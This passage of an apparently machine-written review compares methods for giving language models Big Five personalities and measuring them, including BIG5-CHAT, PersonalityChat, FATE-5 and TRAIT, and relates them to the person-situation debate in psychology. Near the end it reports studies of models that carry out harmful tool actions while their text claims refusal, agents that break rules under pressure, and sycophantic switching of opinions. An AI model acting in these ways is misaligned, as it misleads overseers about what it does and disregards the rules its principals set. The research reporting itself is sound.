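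Vu and colleagues found that disagreeable text was coarse on Twitter but fairly polite in blogs, so an expert trained on social media posts may write replies between friends in the tone of social media. The people who wrote the posts are also young, with a median age of 22 according to Li and colleagues.

### The classifier check

To test whether the experts expressed the intended traits, Li and colleagues had them complete 1,000 posts and ran the classifier on the results. For comparison, GPT-4o-mini completed the same posts from the same five opening words. In a second comparison, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new post based on a topic and an example post. The table shows how often, in percent, the classifier's prediction matched the intended level.

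| Text from | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert models | 82.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 81.0 | 78.5 | 80.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, completing a post | 64.0 | 59.5 | 56.0 | 57.0 | 59.5 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, writing a new post | 65.0 | 78.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 | 84.0 | 78.5 |

The main text reports only the comparison of 80.4% with 59.2%. The last row is in the appendix, and there the experts' lead is only about two points, which could easily be chance with 1,000 posts. GPT-4o-mini is ahead on agreeableness and neuroticism, and nearly all of the experts' remaining advantage is in openness.

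The classifier was also trained on the same posts as the experts. It gives high scores to text that resembles those posts, which the experts were trained to imitate. An independent judge might have found a smaller difference, or none. The check covers only completed posts, so it is weak evidence about the 100,000 replies, which a different model wrote with the expert's help.

Human judges provide better evidence. Two graduate students compared 200 replies from BIG5-CHAT with replies that Llama 3 70B wrote when Li and colleagues simply told it the trait and level. The BIG5-CHAT reply expressed the trait better in 50.3% of cases and worse in 10.0%, with ties in the rest. It was more realistic in 47.8% of cases and less realistic in 10.0%.

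The students' agreement, measured with Cohen's kappa, was 0.50 for expression and 0.55 for realism. Kappa corrects for chance agreement with the formula κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two judges agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. For example, judges who agree on 70% of cases, when chance alone would give 40%, have a kappa of 0.5. Both of the students' scores indicate moderate agreement, which seems acceptable for such a loose judgment.

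### Scoring the trained models by questionnaire

Li and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B and 70B on the dialogues in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used the replies with the desired trait level, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trained the models to prefer those replies over ones with the opposite level. With both methods, the prompt names the trait and level during both training and testing, so the experiment compares an instruction alone with an instruction plus training.

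The table shows the 70B model's average scores across the five traits on the BFI and the 120-item IPIP-NEO. Without any instruction, it scored 3.8 on the BFI and 3.5 on the IPIP-NEO.

| Method | BFI, told "high" | BFI, told "low" | IPIP-NEO, told "high" | IPIP-NEO, told "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten BIG5-CHAT replies as examples in the prompt | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| One-line instruction | 5.0 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 1.4 |
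| List of adjectives | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| SFT | 5.0 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| DPO | 5.0 | 1.4 | 4.9 | 1.2 |

The one-line instruction, "You are a person with high extraversion" (or whichever level and trait apply), already raises the BFI score to 5.0, the top of the scale, so training can't improve on it there. SFT's only advantage on this test is at the low end, where it scores 1.3 and the instruction scores 1.6. A 5.0 shows that the model understood the label and answered accordingly, but not how strongly the trait comes through in conversation, which could differ a great deal between two models with that score.

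A perfect score is also questionable evidence of realism, because a respondent must strongly agree with every positive statement and strongly disagree with every reversed one to get it, which few people would do. Li and colleagues object to prompting partly because it turns traits into caricature, yet by this measure their trained models are at least as extreme as prompted ones.

The list of adjectives does better on the BFI than training does. Li and colleagues leave it out of the main comparison because they worry about circularity, since many of the adjectives, such as "talkative" and "assertive", also appear in the questionnaires. That is a fair reason, but it means the questionnaires can't be used to distinguish the effect of training from that of a list of synonyms.

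Training benefits the 8B model unevenly. SFT and the one-line instruction produce nearly the same average scores on both questionnaires. DPO produces lower scores for "low" on the BFI (1.6 against 2.0) but higher ones on the IPIP-NEO (2.3 against 2.1). After DPO, the 8B model scores 3.8 on the IPIP-NEO for high neuroticism and 3.7 for low, so the label makes almost no difference.

Li and colleagues also compared the correlations between traits in the models with those in 619,000 people who had taken the IPIP-NEO. The distance between the two correlation tables, where zero means identical, was 2.10 for prompting, 2.06 for DPO and 1.55 for SFT. SFT's closer match is more interesting than the high scores, because a model can't achieve it by answering at the extremes. However, DPO was barely closer than prompting, and the models' correlations come from a small number of settings.

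### Reasoning, and replies to new scenes

Changing a model's personality could make it worse at other tasks, so Li and colleagues tested the 70B model on reasoning and knowledge. It averaged 54.5% without any personality. After SFT, the "high" models averaged 60.1% and the "low" models 59.1%. High conscientiousness and agreeableness were associated with better results, as were low extraversion and neuroticism. Li and colleagues compare this pattern with findings about people.

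Nearly all of the increase comes from one test, CommonsenseQA, where the score rose from 27% to between 66% and 79%. The test has five answer options, so 27% is barely above guessing, which is implausibly low for a model of this size. Perhaps the original model had trouble with the answer format and the training fixed that. SFT changed scores on the other tests only slightly, raising some and lowering others.

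The other methods can produce very large differences between traits. After DPO, the model solved 91.0% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K with low neuroticism and 15.2% with high neuroticism. A model trained for high neuroticism may score lower because it fails to give answers in the expected form. This pattern did not hold in the 8B model, where high neuroticism often came with better results. Developers should test each trained model on its actual task rather than assume that a conscientious one will be more capable.

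An experiment in the appendix is closer to the purpose of the dataset. Li and colleagues had the models reply to SODA scenes that were not in the training data, then used the classifier to rate the trait level of the replies. DPO did significantly better than the one-line instruction, while SFT did about as well as the instruction. On the questionnaires, by contrast, SFT and DPO were nearly equal for the 70B model. DPO trains the model directly on the contrast between high and low replies, which may make that contrast easier to detect. The experiment would be more convincing with human readers, since the ratings still come from the classifier trained on posts.

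### PersonalityChat: guessing the traits, then writing the chat

Lotfi and colleagues started from PersonaChat, a popular dataset of 10,907 conversations between paid online workers. Each worker chatted with a stranger while playing an assigned persona. The personas list four to six facts, such as "I love dogs" and "I live in Alabama", but contain no trait scores.

ChatGPT rated each persona on the five traits as "probably low", "probably high" or "no clues". Lotfi and colleagues had to ask for a "rough speculation" because ChatGPT otherwise tended to refuse to judge people on so little information. That caution was reasonable, since "no clues" was the most common label for four of the five traits, and personas received a high or low label for an average of only 2.3 traits.

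Some of the guesses rest on little evidence. ChatGPT rated one persona high in neuroticism because she diets a lot and so may be insecure about her appearance. It rated an elementary school teacher high in agreeableness on the grounds that moving in with her boyfriend and having favourite colours showed a desire for harmony.

Two trained annotators labelled 100 personas for comparison with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's labels differed from theirs on an average of 1.88 of the five traits, compared with 3.42 for random labels. One side chose "high" and the other "low" for the same trait only about once in eight personas. This level of agreement seems good enough for Lotfi and colleagues, who needed plausible labels more than correct ones.

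PersonalityChat set the number of traits for each persona at one, two or three. If ChatGPT had given more "high" or "low" labels than that, PersonalityChat kept a random selection of them. If ChatGPT had given fewer, PersonalityChat changed "no clues" labels to "high" or "low" at random, so some labels have nothing to do with the persona. These random labels were meant to stop the model from expressing a trait only by repeating the matching facts.

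ChatGPT then wrote a whole conversation from two personas, with trait labels for the second speaker only. Lotfi and colleagues specified in the prompt that this speaker was not aware of the traits, to prevent lines like "I am a very conscientious person". They also tried having two copies of ChatGPT talk to each other, but the copies tended to give long, helpful answers. The final dataset has as many dialogues as PersonaChat and cost about 15 dollars to generate.

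The traits can be hard to spot. In one conversation, the second speaker, who has low conscientiousness, talks about a golden retriever, tacos and going for walks. The only hint of the trait is a remark about being too clumsy to skateboard, and clumsiness isn't really a lack of conscientiousness.

PersonalityChat's conversations are smoother but less varied than PersonaChat's. Its vocabulary is about 11,100 words, compared with 18,700 for PersonaChat, and its speakers copy longer phrases from their personas. Lotfi and colleagues trained small models on each dataset without the trait labels, and human judges preferred the replies of the model trained on PersonalityChat, by 77% to 7% for the smallest model. This result concerns fluency and coherence and isn't evidence about personality.

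### Do the labels change the replies?

To test the labels, Lotfi and colleagues trained BART, an older and fairly small language model, giving it the traits, the persona and the preceding conversation as input. They then had it write eleven replies to each of about 8,000 conversation contexts, one for each trait at each level and one without any trait.

They counted the words, question marks and exclamation marks in each reply, and used a separate model to rate how positive it was. Replies were longer, more positive and more engaging for high openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and for low neuroticism. The differences were larger for openness, extraversion and agreeableness than for conscientiousness and neuroticism.

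These counts show that the labels affect the replies, but they can't show that each label has a distinct effect. All five traits shifted the replies between the same two extremes, dull and short or cheerful and chatty. The typical phrases also overlapped across traits. "Whatever" was more frequent than usual with low openness, low conscientiousness and low agreeableness, and "not really into" with low openness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism. The model may have partly learned a single contrast between an enthusiastic speaker and a bored one.

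Other phrases fit one trait well. With high openness, the model wrote "try new things" 42 times, compared with 13 times without a label. With low agreeableness, it wrote "sounds boring" 81 times instead of once, and with high neuroticism, it wrote "anxious" 48 times instead of twice. Lotfi and colleagues found no typical phrases for low neuroticism.

They also had people judge whole conversations. The trained model chatted with a second model that played the user, once with the high label for a trait and once with the low label, using the same personas both times. There were 100 of these pairs for each trait, or 500 in total. A psychology student and an annotator without a psychology background read each pair and decided in which conversation the model showed more of the trait.

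| Trait | Chose the "high" dialogue | Tie | Chose the "low" dialogue | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 66% | 18% | 16% | 0.56 |
| Conscientiousness | 36% | 40% | 24% | 0.29 |
| Extraversion | 64% | 20% | 16% | 0.46 |
| Agreeableness | 72% | 14% | 14% | 0.49 |
| Neuroticism | 42% | 46% | 14% | 0.25 |

(The published figures for neuroticism add up to 102%.)

The judges usually recognised openness, extraversion and agreeableness. They often saw no difference in conscientiousness and neuroticism, and they agreed less with each other on those traits. When they did choose a side, they were right three times out of four on neuroticism but only 60% of the time on conscientiousness.

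Lotfi and colleagues do not explain the difference in detail, but the set-up suggests some reasons. Two strangers chatting about music and pets have plenty of chances to show curiosity or warmth, but few to meet a deadline or forget an appointment. Li and colleagues cite research finding that conscientiousness shows more in what people do than in how much they say, and a conversation of a dozen short lines shows very little of what people do.

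For neuroticism, the trouble is probably at the low end. The model produces a calm, contented speaker even without a label, writing "I'm doing well" 266 times, so asking for low neuroticism left little to change. The high label did have an effect, but only when the topic was something a person could worry about.

The personas may also have obscured the traits. In one pair of conversations, the persona is a recovering alcoholic who takes many medications. In the high-conscientiousness version, he mentions that he plans his meals ahead, which is a good sign of the trait. But the same persona facts appear in both conversations, and a reader may react more to the alcoholism than to the meal plan. Lotfi and colleagues tried to limit this problem by using only personas with at most two high or low labels, but they acknowledge that it remains.

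The tests covered only one trait at a time, although many of the training dialogues combined two or three. A developer who wants a model that is both open and introverted would need a new test for that combination.

### The two datasets side by side

| | BIG5-CHAT | PersonalityChat |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the trait label | Trait scores of social media posts, probably estimated from their words | ChatGPT's guesses from four to six facts, with some random labels |
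| Unit of text | One reply to one line | A whole chat of about 17 turns, with traits for one speaker |
| Evaluator | A classifier for the experts, two students for the replies, and mainly questionnaires for the trained models | Counts of words, punctuation and sentiment, and two people who compared dialogues |
| What a good result shows | The trained model describes itself as the label demands | People who know which trait to look for can tell "high" from "low" in small talk |

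PersonalityChat's human comparison is closer to what a user would notice, but it used a small, old model and only two judges. BIG5-CHAT uses larger models and reports many more results, most of which measure how the models describe themselves. A developer could reasonably train on BIG5-CHAT and then evaluate the resulting model by comparing pairs of conversations, as PersonalityChat did.

### Scoring dialogue and questionnaires separately

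In *FATE-5*, Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026) used both kinds of test on the same models. Their method, also named FATE-5, takes five target scores from 0 to 100 instead of the labels "high" and "low". A small network turns these scores into 64 vectors that precede the text in the model's input. They trained this network on about 30,000 examples from BIG5-CHAT and 16,000 Reddit comments by people with known trait scores. They also trained it to make the model answer the BFI and the IPIP-NEO according to the target scores. A final round of DPO made the conversations more natural.

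In the dialogue test, two copies of a model with different random targets talk for ten turns. They discuss a topic that should bring out the trait being tested, such as daily habits for conscientiousness or a stressful deadline for neuroticism. Choosing topics this way partly solves the problem that PersonalityChat had with small talk. Judges then pick the copy that shows more of the trait and rate how natural the dialogue sounds. Guessing would pick the right copy half the time.

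In the questionnaire test, the model answers two inventories not used in training. Cho and colleagues vary the target for one trait from 0 to 100 and calculate the correlation between target and score. They also measure the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the typical distance between target and score, for 25 random profiles. A model that always scored 50 would have an RMSE of about 28.9 points.

They compared FATE-5 with four other methods. Prompting, taken from *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025), simply states the target scores in words, for example that the model's openness is 75 out of 100. Activation steering adds a vector for each trait to the model's internal activations. PsychAdapter and DPG both use a trained network that alters the model's internal processing according to the target scores. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, with three AI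 models as judges of the dialogues:

| Method | Trait recognised in dialogue (%) | Naturalness (0–100) | Questionnaire correlation | Questionnaire error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 63.7 | 39.4 | 0.93 | 20.7 |
| Activation steering | 77.3 | 2.6 | 0.45 | 28.8 |
| PsychAdapter | 77.0 | 14.7 | 0.67 | 28.8 |
| DPG | 66.7 | 33.8 | 0.74 | 28.5 |
| FATE-5 | 75.3 | 43.0 | 0.99 | 10.5 |

Activation steering ranks first in dialogue but last on the questionnaires, while prompting ranks last in dialogue and second on the questionnaires. The best method therefore depends on the test, which is a good reason to be careful with BIG5-CHAT's questionnaire results. The naturalness column shows that the judges found the activation-steered text almost unreadable, even though its traits were easy to recognise.

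Each figure in the dialogue column comes from 100 dialogues, so the standard error is about four points. Small differences therefore mean little, and the top three methods are practically tied. Human raters also judged ten dialogues per method. They ranked FATE-5 first for trait recognition (78.7%, against 73.3% for prompting) but rated prompting as more natural (74.4 against 67.8). The AI judges ranked these two methods in the opposite order on naturalness.

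When Cho and colleagues removed the questionnaire answers from FATE-5's training, the judges recognised the trait in only 51.3% of dialogues, no better than guessing. In this system at least, training on questionnaire answers helped the model express the trait in conversation, even though questionnaire scores poorly predicted which of the competing methods would do so.

The same training makes the comparison in the questionnaire columns somewhat unfair. FATE-5 had not trained on either test inventory, but one of them, the BFI-2, is a revision of the BFI, which it had trained on. None of the competing methods had trained on any questionnaire. The dialogue results are a fairer comparison, and in them FATE-5 sounds more natural than the other methods, with about the same level of trait recognition.

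## Finding where each instrument assumes consistent traits

Researchers who call a model's personality consistent may mean any of four things.

| Consistency over | What stays the same | Example of a model that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewordings | The answer to one question, whatever its phrasing or option order | Recommends the party when that option comes first and the quiet night in when that one does |
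| Situation classes | How much of the trait the model shows, compared with other models, in different kinds of scene | Haggles harder than its rivals but is the most timid of them at comforting people |
| Response formats | The level of the trait in multiple choice, self-ratings and conversation | Picks the sociable option on a test and writes curt replies in a chat |
| Countries | The level of the trait with users and scenes from different places | Speaks bluntly to an American manager and defers to a Japanese one |

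Lee and colleagues ask in the title of the TRAIT paper whether models have a "consistent personality", but their three reliability checks (instruction template, option order and paraphrase) all concern rewordings. A model can pass these checks and still vary by situation, format and country. For example, a model might always push back in negotiations and hold back when consoling someone. Rewording a negotiation doesn't turn it into a consolation, so the model's answers would stay the same even though its assertiveness depends entirely on the situation. A model could also pass while being sociable in multiple choice and curt in conversation, or blunt in one country and deferential in another.

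Rewordings still matter because answers that change with the wording make scores noisy, and noise lowers the correlation between any two scores. If two scales each have a reliability of 0.6, the highest correlation to expect between them is √(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.6, even when the underlying tendencies are identical. Researchers therefore need stable answers before they can measure consistency across situations, formats or countries, but stability under rewording is not evidence of that broader consistency.

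### Two models with the same score

A hypothetical test of assertiveness consists of negotiation scenes and consolation scenes. Model A picks the assertive option in 80% of the negotiations and 20% of the consolations, and model B does the reverse. The last three columns show their trait scores for different mixes of scenes.

| | Negotiations | Consolations | Half negotiations | 70% negotiations | 30% negotiations |
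|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 20 | 50 | 62 | 38 |
| Model B | 20 | 80 | 50 | 38 | 62 |

If the test has equal numbers of each scene, both models score 50 even though they respond in opposite ways. Model A holds out for a better price and listens quietly to someone whose father has died, while model B gives the discount and tells the bereaved person to get out of the house more.

The other two mixes are arguably more worrying because Model A ranks as the more assertive model in one and the less assertive in the other, although neither model has changed. Whoever chooses the scenes therefore determines the ranking, perhaps without knowing it.

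A model can behave differently in different situations without being inconsistent. Nearly everyone is more assertive in a negotiation than at a bedside. If model A scored 80 for assertiveness in negotiations and 40 at bedsides, and model B scored 60 and 20, their averages of 60 and 40 would rank them correctly in both settings. But each average would be 20 points away from that model's score in either setting. A single score may therefore be good enough for ranking models but poor at predicting what one of them will do.

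### Mischel's challenge and Epstein's reply

Psychologists argued about the same problem in people for decades, in what is known as the person-situation debate. It grew out of Walter Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*, whose argument he revisited in *From Personality and Assessment (1968) to Personality Science, 2009*. If extraversion is a broad trait, the most talkative people at a party should also be among the most talkative in a seminar, even if everyone talks less there. Researchers test this by correlating people's behaviour in one situation with their behaviour in another. According to Fleeson's *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, Mischel reviewed several such studies and found correlations no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4.

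A correlation of 0.3 is weak. If behaviour follows a bell curve, the more talkative of two party guests will also be the more talkative in the seminar about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Many psychologists concluded that traits did not exist.

Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act is a poor measurement. Someone may be quiet at a party because of a headache, but such accidents should largely cancel out over many occasions. The size of the effect can be calculated with the formula for coefficient alpha, which psychologists call the Spearman-Brown formula when they use it this way. If behaviour in any two situations correlates at 0.3, averages over two comparable sets of ten situations correlate at 0.81, and averages over sets of twenty at 0.90.

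Data from daily life fit this reply. Diener and Larsen, in *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational*, collected reports from 42 people on 3,512 randomly chosen occasions. Single responses were rarely very consistent, but people's average levels tended to be stable over time and consistent across situations.

The formula also implies that a highly repeatable score on a large benchmark is not evidence that the trait holds across situations. TRAIT has 1,000 questions per trait. If models' answers to any two of its scenes correlated at only 0.05, knowing how a model behaves in one scene would be almost useless for predicting its behavior in another. The trait score would still correlate at 0.98 with the score from a second, comparable set of 1,000 questions, because averaging over that many answers recovers a stable difference between models.

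In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, Mischel and Shoda (1995) compare averages to climate. It is useful to know that San Francisco is cooler and wetter than Los Angeles, but a meteorologist who studied only such averages would give up on forecasting the weather.

### If-then patterns at a summer camp

Epstein's method treats whatever is left after averaging as noise. Shoda, Mischel and Wright tested that idea in a 1994 study of children aged 7 to 13 at a residential summer camp. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks.

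The researchers first had to decide what counted as a situation. Earlier studies had used places and activities, such as the dining hall or woodworking, but a child can meet both praise and insults in a dining hall. So they asked children and staff to describe particular campers and noted the conditions that came up, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". Two features recurred, namely whether the encounter was pleasant and whether the other person was an adult or a child. From these the researchers chose five situations:

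- another child teases, provokes or threatens the child
- an adult warns the child
- an adult excludes the child from an activity for a while
- another child makes a friendly approach
- an adult praises the child

Most children shout more when teased than when praised. To remove such shared effects, the researchers converted each child's behaviour to a standard score within each situation, where 0 is the camp average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. They divided each child's encounters into two sets, calculated a profile across the five situations for each set, and correlated the two profiles. If a child's behaviour were only a general level plus noise, these correlations would average zero.

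They averaged 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly or helpful talk. Child 9 was more than two standard deviations above the camp average in verbal aggression when an adult gave a warning, but below average when another child made a friendly approach. This profile was almost the same in both sets, with a correlation of 0.89. Child 28 was most aggressive, compared with other children, when another child was being friendly. Mischel and Shoda call such regularities if-then patterns, such as "if an adult warns child 9, then the child shouts".

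The evidence is stronger for some behaviours than for others. When the researchers looked only at the three unpleasant situations, the profiles for verbal aggression and compliance were as stable as before (0.48 and 0.45), but those for whining and friendly talk were no longer clearly above zero. Some of a person's variation around their average is meaningful, though not all of it, and taking the average discards the meaningful part along with the noise.

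Mischel and Shoda also reanalysed a study of conscientiousness in 63 college students, whom observers had watched in classrooms, dormitories and the library. Students who considered themselves consistent did not behave more uniformly across situations than the others. However, their if-then profiles were more stable, with an average correlation near 0.5, while the other students' profiles were hardly stable at all. Someone who says "I'm always conscientious" may be right about having a fixed pattern, such as never missing a deadline and never tidying the room. This is another reason to be cautious with self-report questionnaires, since even an accurate self-description may not imply the same behaviour everywhere.

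### Traits as distributions

Fleeson's studies, first published in 2001, suggest that both sides of the debate were right. Participants typically carried a handheld computer for a few weeks and rated their current behaviour several times a day on five traits, from 1 to 7. Each person's ratings for a trait form a distribution with a centre and a spread.

The typical person's behaviour varied more from one occasion to the next than people's averages differed from one another, and it varied about as much as their emotions did. However, a person's average in one week correlated at about 0.9 with their average in another, which Fleeson describes as among the highest correlations in psychology. Traits therefore predict how someone will act on average very well, but predict what they will do at a given moment poorly. Fleeson adds that people differ reliably in how much their behaviour varies, so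 variability may be a personality characteristic in its own right.

Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2015), in *Whole Trait Theory*, turned this into a general account in which a trait has two parts. The descriptive part is the distribution of a person's states, such as how extraverted they are at a given moment. The explanatory part consists of the mental processes that produce those states, such as the person's goals and beliefs. For example, an extraverted person talks a lot when they want to make friends but reads when they want to pass an exam.

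The descriptive part is easy to apply to language models because anyone can collect a model's answers in many situations and plot them. The explanatory part is harder to apply because it would require evidence that something in the model functions as a goal. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) use Whole Trait Theory to ask whether a model that changes its manner between tasks is being inconsistent or adapting as a person would.

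Trait activation theory (Tett and Burnett, 2003), as Han and colleagues summarise it, holds that traits are potentials that people express when a situation activates a relevant goal. A careful person and a careless one behave much alike while waiting for a lift, because there is nothing to be careful about. PersonalityChat's small talk likewise offered few occasions to show conscientiousness. A scene without such an occasion is not evidence of a low level of the trait, but a forced-choice test still records an answer.

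The same trait can also appear as different behavior in different situations. Han and colleagues note that extraverts may be especially sociable in friendly company but more assertive, or even aggressive, in a negotiation. A scorer who looks only for cheerful chatter would miss the extraversion in the negotiation.

### Where the assumption enters each instrument

All three resources summarise or label behaviour without regard to the situation, but at different steps, which affects how easily a user can correct for it.

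| Consistency over | TRAIT | BIG5-CHAT | PersonalityChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation classes | One percentage for 1,000 scenes | One label, applied with the same strength in 10,000 scenes | One label for a whole chat, always between strangers |
| Response formats | Scores come only from multiple choice | Training uses replies, while testing relies mainly on questionnaires | Training and testing both use chat |
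| Countries | GPT-4 wrote the scenes and the scoring key, in English | The style comes from social media posts by mostly young people | ChatGPT inferred traits without regard to local norms |

TRAIT assumes consistent traits at the last step, when it counts every question equally towards the score. The number of negotiations or consolations among the 1,000 scenes depends on which entries were drawn at random from the knowledge graph and which of those GPT-4 classified as relevant, not on a deliberate choice. Users can still undo the averaging, because they have the model's answer to every question. But the dataset has no field for the class of situation, so they would have to sort the questions into classes themselves before they could compute a situational profile.

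BIG5-CHAT builds the assumption of consistent traits into its data. Its expert models learned how high extraversion sounds from standalone posts, not replies. When they helped write the dialogues, the label and the factor γ stayed the same whether Speaker X was announcing a party or a death. The large model read X's line, so the content fits the scene, but the "high" speaker is meant to be more extraverted than the "low" speaker in every scene. In effect, this sets the correlation between situations to 1, while Mischel found 0.3 to 0.4 in people.

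Li and colleagues criticise prompted models for not adapting to social context as people do, and they concede that the Big Five may miss differences between cultures and contexts. But their method has no step that would let the label vary with the scene.

The paired design offers a way around this because every scene has both a high and a low reply. A developer could sort the scenes into classes, then train something like model A on the high-extraversion replies for negotiations and the low-extraversion replies for consolations. This would require no new text, although the replies would still read like social media posts.

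PersonalityChat applies one label to a whole conversation, for which Lotfi and colleagues requested 12 to 16 utterances. That seems harmless, since a chat of this length takes only a few minutes and the situation hardly changes. The larger problem is that all 10,907 dialogues have the same setting, in which two strangers talk online and neither can see the other's persona. The dataset therefore contains almost no information about how an agreeable speaker handles a complaint or a bereavement. A developer who trains a model on these chats and uses it to handle complaints is assuming that agreeableness carries over, without any data from the new setting to check this.

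Some of ChatGPT's trait guesses also ignore culture. One persona is a free-spirited death metal fan whose family is from India and whose mother is very traditional. ChatGPT rated this person as probably low in agreeableness because the contrast with the mother suggested a conflict of values. Whether living differently from one's mother is disagreeable depends a good deal on the family and the country, and ChatGPT's explanation mentions neither. Dey and colleagues criticize such resources for this kind of judgment.

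### The case for a single score

An average is a legitimate summary of a trait, and strong evidence from humans supports it. Fleeson lists happiness, career success, marital satisfaction and longevity among the outcomes that traits predict, even though the questionnaires behind those findings measure almost nothing about if-then patterns. A single measure of a model's extraversion should probably be its average over many varied scenes.

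Lee and colleagues wrote five scenes for each personality description because they expected a model's answers to vary with the situation, and the answers did vary. Across eight models, the five answers split three to two on 52% of the agreeableness descriptions and 53% of the extraversion ones. On narcissism, all five answers agreed for 61% of the descriptions. Lee and colleagues conclude that a model's personality depends heavily on the situation, as a person's does. To deal with such variation, Epstein recommended averaging over diverse scenes, which is much better than relying on one.

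However, the splits are weaker evidence of situational behaviour than they look. Five tosses of a fair coin split two to three 62.5% of the time. Reversing the options changed about a third of these models' answers on the Big Five questions, so some of the variation between scenes is probably noise. Separating noise from a real effect of the situation requires several wordings of each scene and a statistical breakdown of the variance.

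The two training datasets can be defended differently, because a single label can serve as a specification for the model rather than a claim about psychology. The maker of a children's game may want a character who is cheerful in every scene, including the ones where the player loses, and a label that ignores the situation suits that purpose. Consistency is then a goal, and the developer only has to check whether the trained model achieves it.

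The defence is weakest when someone uses an average to predict behaviour in a new setting. People's weekly averages are probably so stable partly because their weeks resemble each other, with the same office, family and choir practice. A model tested on a benchmark and then used to handle refunds faces a different mix of situations.

### Which uses of a trait score need the assumption

Some uses of a score do not require traits to be consistent across situations. A researcher can compare two models' averages on the same set of scenes, as long as the conclusion is about those scenes or a similar mix. A developer can run TRAIT before and after a round of training, and a large change in the score will show that something has changed. But an unchanged score does not rule out a change in behaviour. If training turned model A into model B, the score would stay at 50 while the model's behaviour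 changed completely.

Predicting how a model will behave in a particular situation depends on the assumption that its traits are consistent across situations, and so does ranking models for a job that consists mostly of one kind of conversation. Inferring how a model behaves in chat from a multiple-choice test also requires consistency across response formats, and using an American result for a launch abroad requires consistency across countries. Evidence for one kind of consistency does not establish another.

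A company's risk in assuming consistent traits depends partly on how extreme the score is. If a class of situation makes up a share *w* of the test and the model gives a certain kind of answer to a share *m* of all questions, its rate of that answer within the class can be at most *m*/*w*. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.3 for psychopathy, meaning it gave high-psychopathy answers to about three questions in 1,000. Even if all three came from a single class of 100 scenes, the rate in that class would be only 3%. The rate is therefore low in every sizeable class in the test, but the score doesn't show that it is low in situations the test leaves out.

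A model can score high on a trait overall and still choose the opposite answer most of the time in one type of scene. GPT-4 Turbo scored 92.6 for conscientiousness, which means it preferred a careless answer on 74 questions. All 74 could be among 100 scenes of one type, such as those with a tired user late at night, and the model would then give careless advice in about three out of four of them. Its extraversion score of 35.3 is low enough that it could choose the outgoing answer in all 100 scenes of one type, and high enough that it could choose it in none.

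## Checking whether test answers match behaviour

Few studies have checked whether a model's TRAIT answers match how it behaves in conversations and in its own work. Several have checked this for questionnaires and other scenario tests, with mostly discouraging results.

### From describing to doing

Suppose a shop wants an agreeable model to handle complaints. It could look for the trait in at least five ways:

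| Response | What the model receives | A highly agreeable response |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description | The statement "I am kind to people" | Agrees strongly |
| Advice | A shop assistant's question about a customer who is shouting | Recommends hearing the customer out |
| Choice between options | A question with four prewritten answers | Picks the patient one |
| Free text | The customer's angry message | Writes a patient reply |
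| Action in a task | The message and access to the refund system | Looks for a solution that the shop's rules allow |

In TRAIT, a model gives advice by choosing from a set of options. It may not follow that advice itself, and without the options it may write something quite unlike the one it picked. For example, recognising a patient reply to a customer who has just sworn is easier than writing one.

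Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which show in their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models by comparing the general principles they state with their decisions in concrete scenarios. TRAIT would count as a measure of revealed preferences by that definition, although the choices a model makes in the test affect no one.

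The form of the question can change which models appear to have more of a trait. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote self-rating questions and multiple-choice scenarios about the same tendencies, such as hedging and apologising. Across the 25 models, scores from the two formats had an average correlation of −0.07, so a model's rank in one format was practically useless for predicting its rank in the other. Each tendency had only five scenarios, so noise may explain part of the low correlation.

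What a model writes can also differ from what it does. *Lumen-bench* (2026) examined 16,822 cases in which models made a substantive call to a software tool. In 8.6% of them, the model carried out a harmful action while refusing or objecting in its text, so someone who read only the text would have counted these cases as refusals. The figure was 50% for Llama 4 Scout, while three models, including GPT-5.4, made no such calls.

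In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), agents expressed strong commitment to following the rules in every run, but broke them under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs, depending on the model. Because agents expressed this commitment whether or not they later broke the rules, it could not be used to predict which runs would have violations.

### Trait scores and behavioural tasks

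The best-known test of questionnaires against behaviour is by Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*. They gave 12 instruction-tuned models the BFI and a questionnaire about self-regulation, which covers self-control and sticking to goals. The models ranged from Qwen2.5 1.5B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each answered under three system prompts and three temperature settings (temperature controls how random the output is), with three runs of each combination. They then did tasks adapted from psychology:

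- In a card game, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards earn points and bad ones lose them, so turning over more cards is riskier.
- In a test of stereotyping, it matches words such as "good" and "bad" with names associated with different social groups.
- In a test of honesty, it answers factual questions and states its confidence, then rates its confidence again on review. One score compares confidence with accuracy, and another compares the two confidence ratings.
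- In a test of sycophancy, it answers a moral dilemma, then sees the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. Switching to the user's side counts as sycophantic.

Human research suggests which way the association should run for most pairs of a trait and a task. For example, people with more self-regulation tend to take fewer risks. In the models, about 24% of the associations were statistically significant. We would expect about 5% if traits and tasks were unrelated, so some of the associations may be real. But only 52% of the significant ones ran in the human direction, about what chance would give, so a user who knew a model's score still couldn't tell which way its behaviour would lean.

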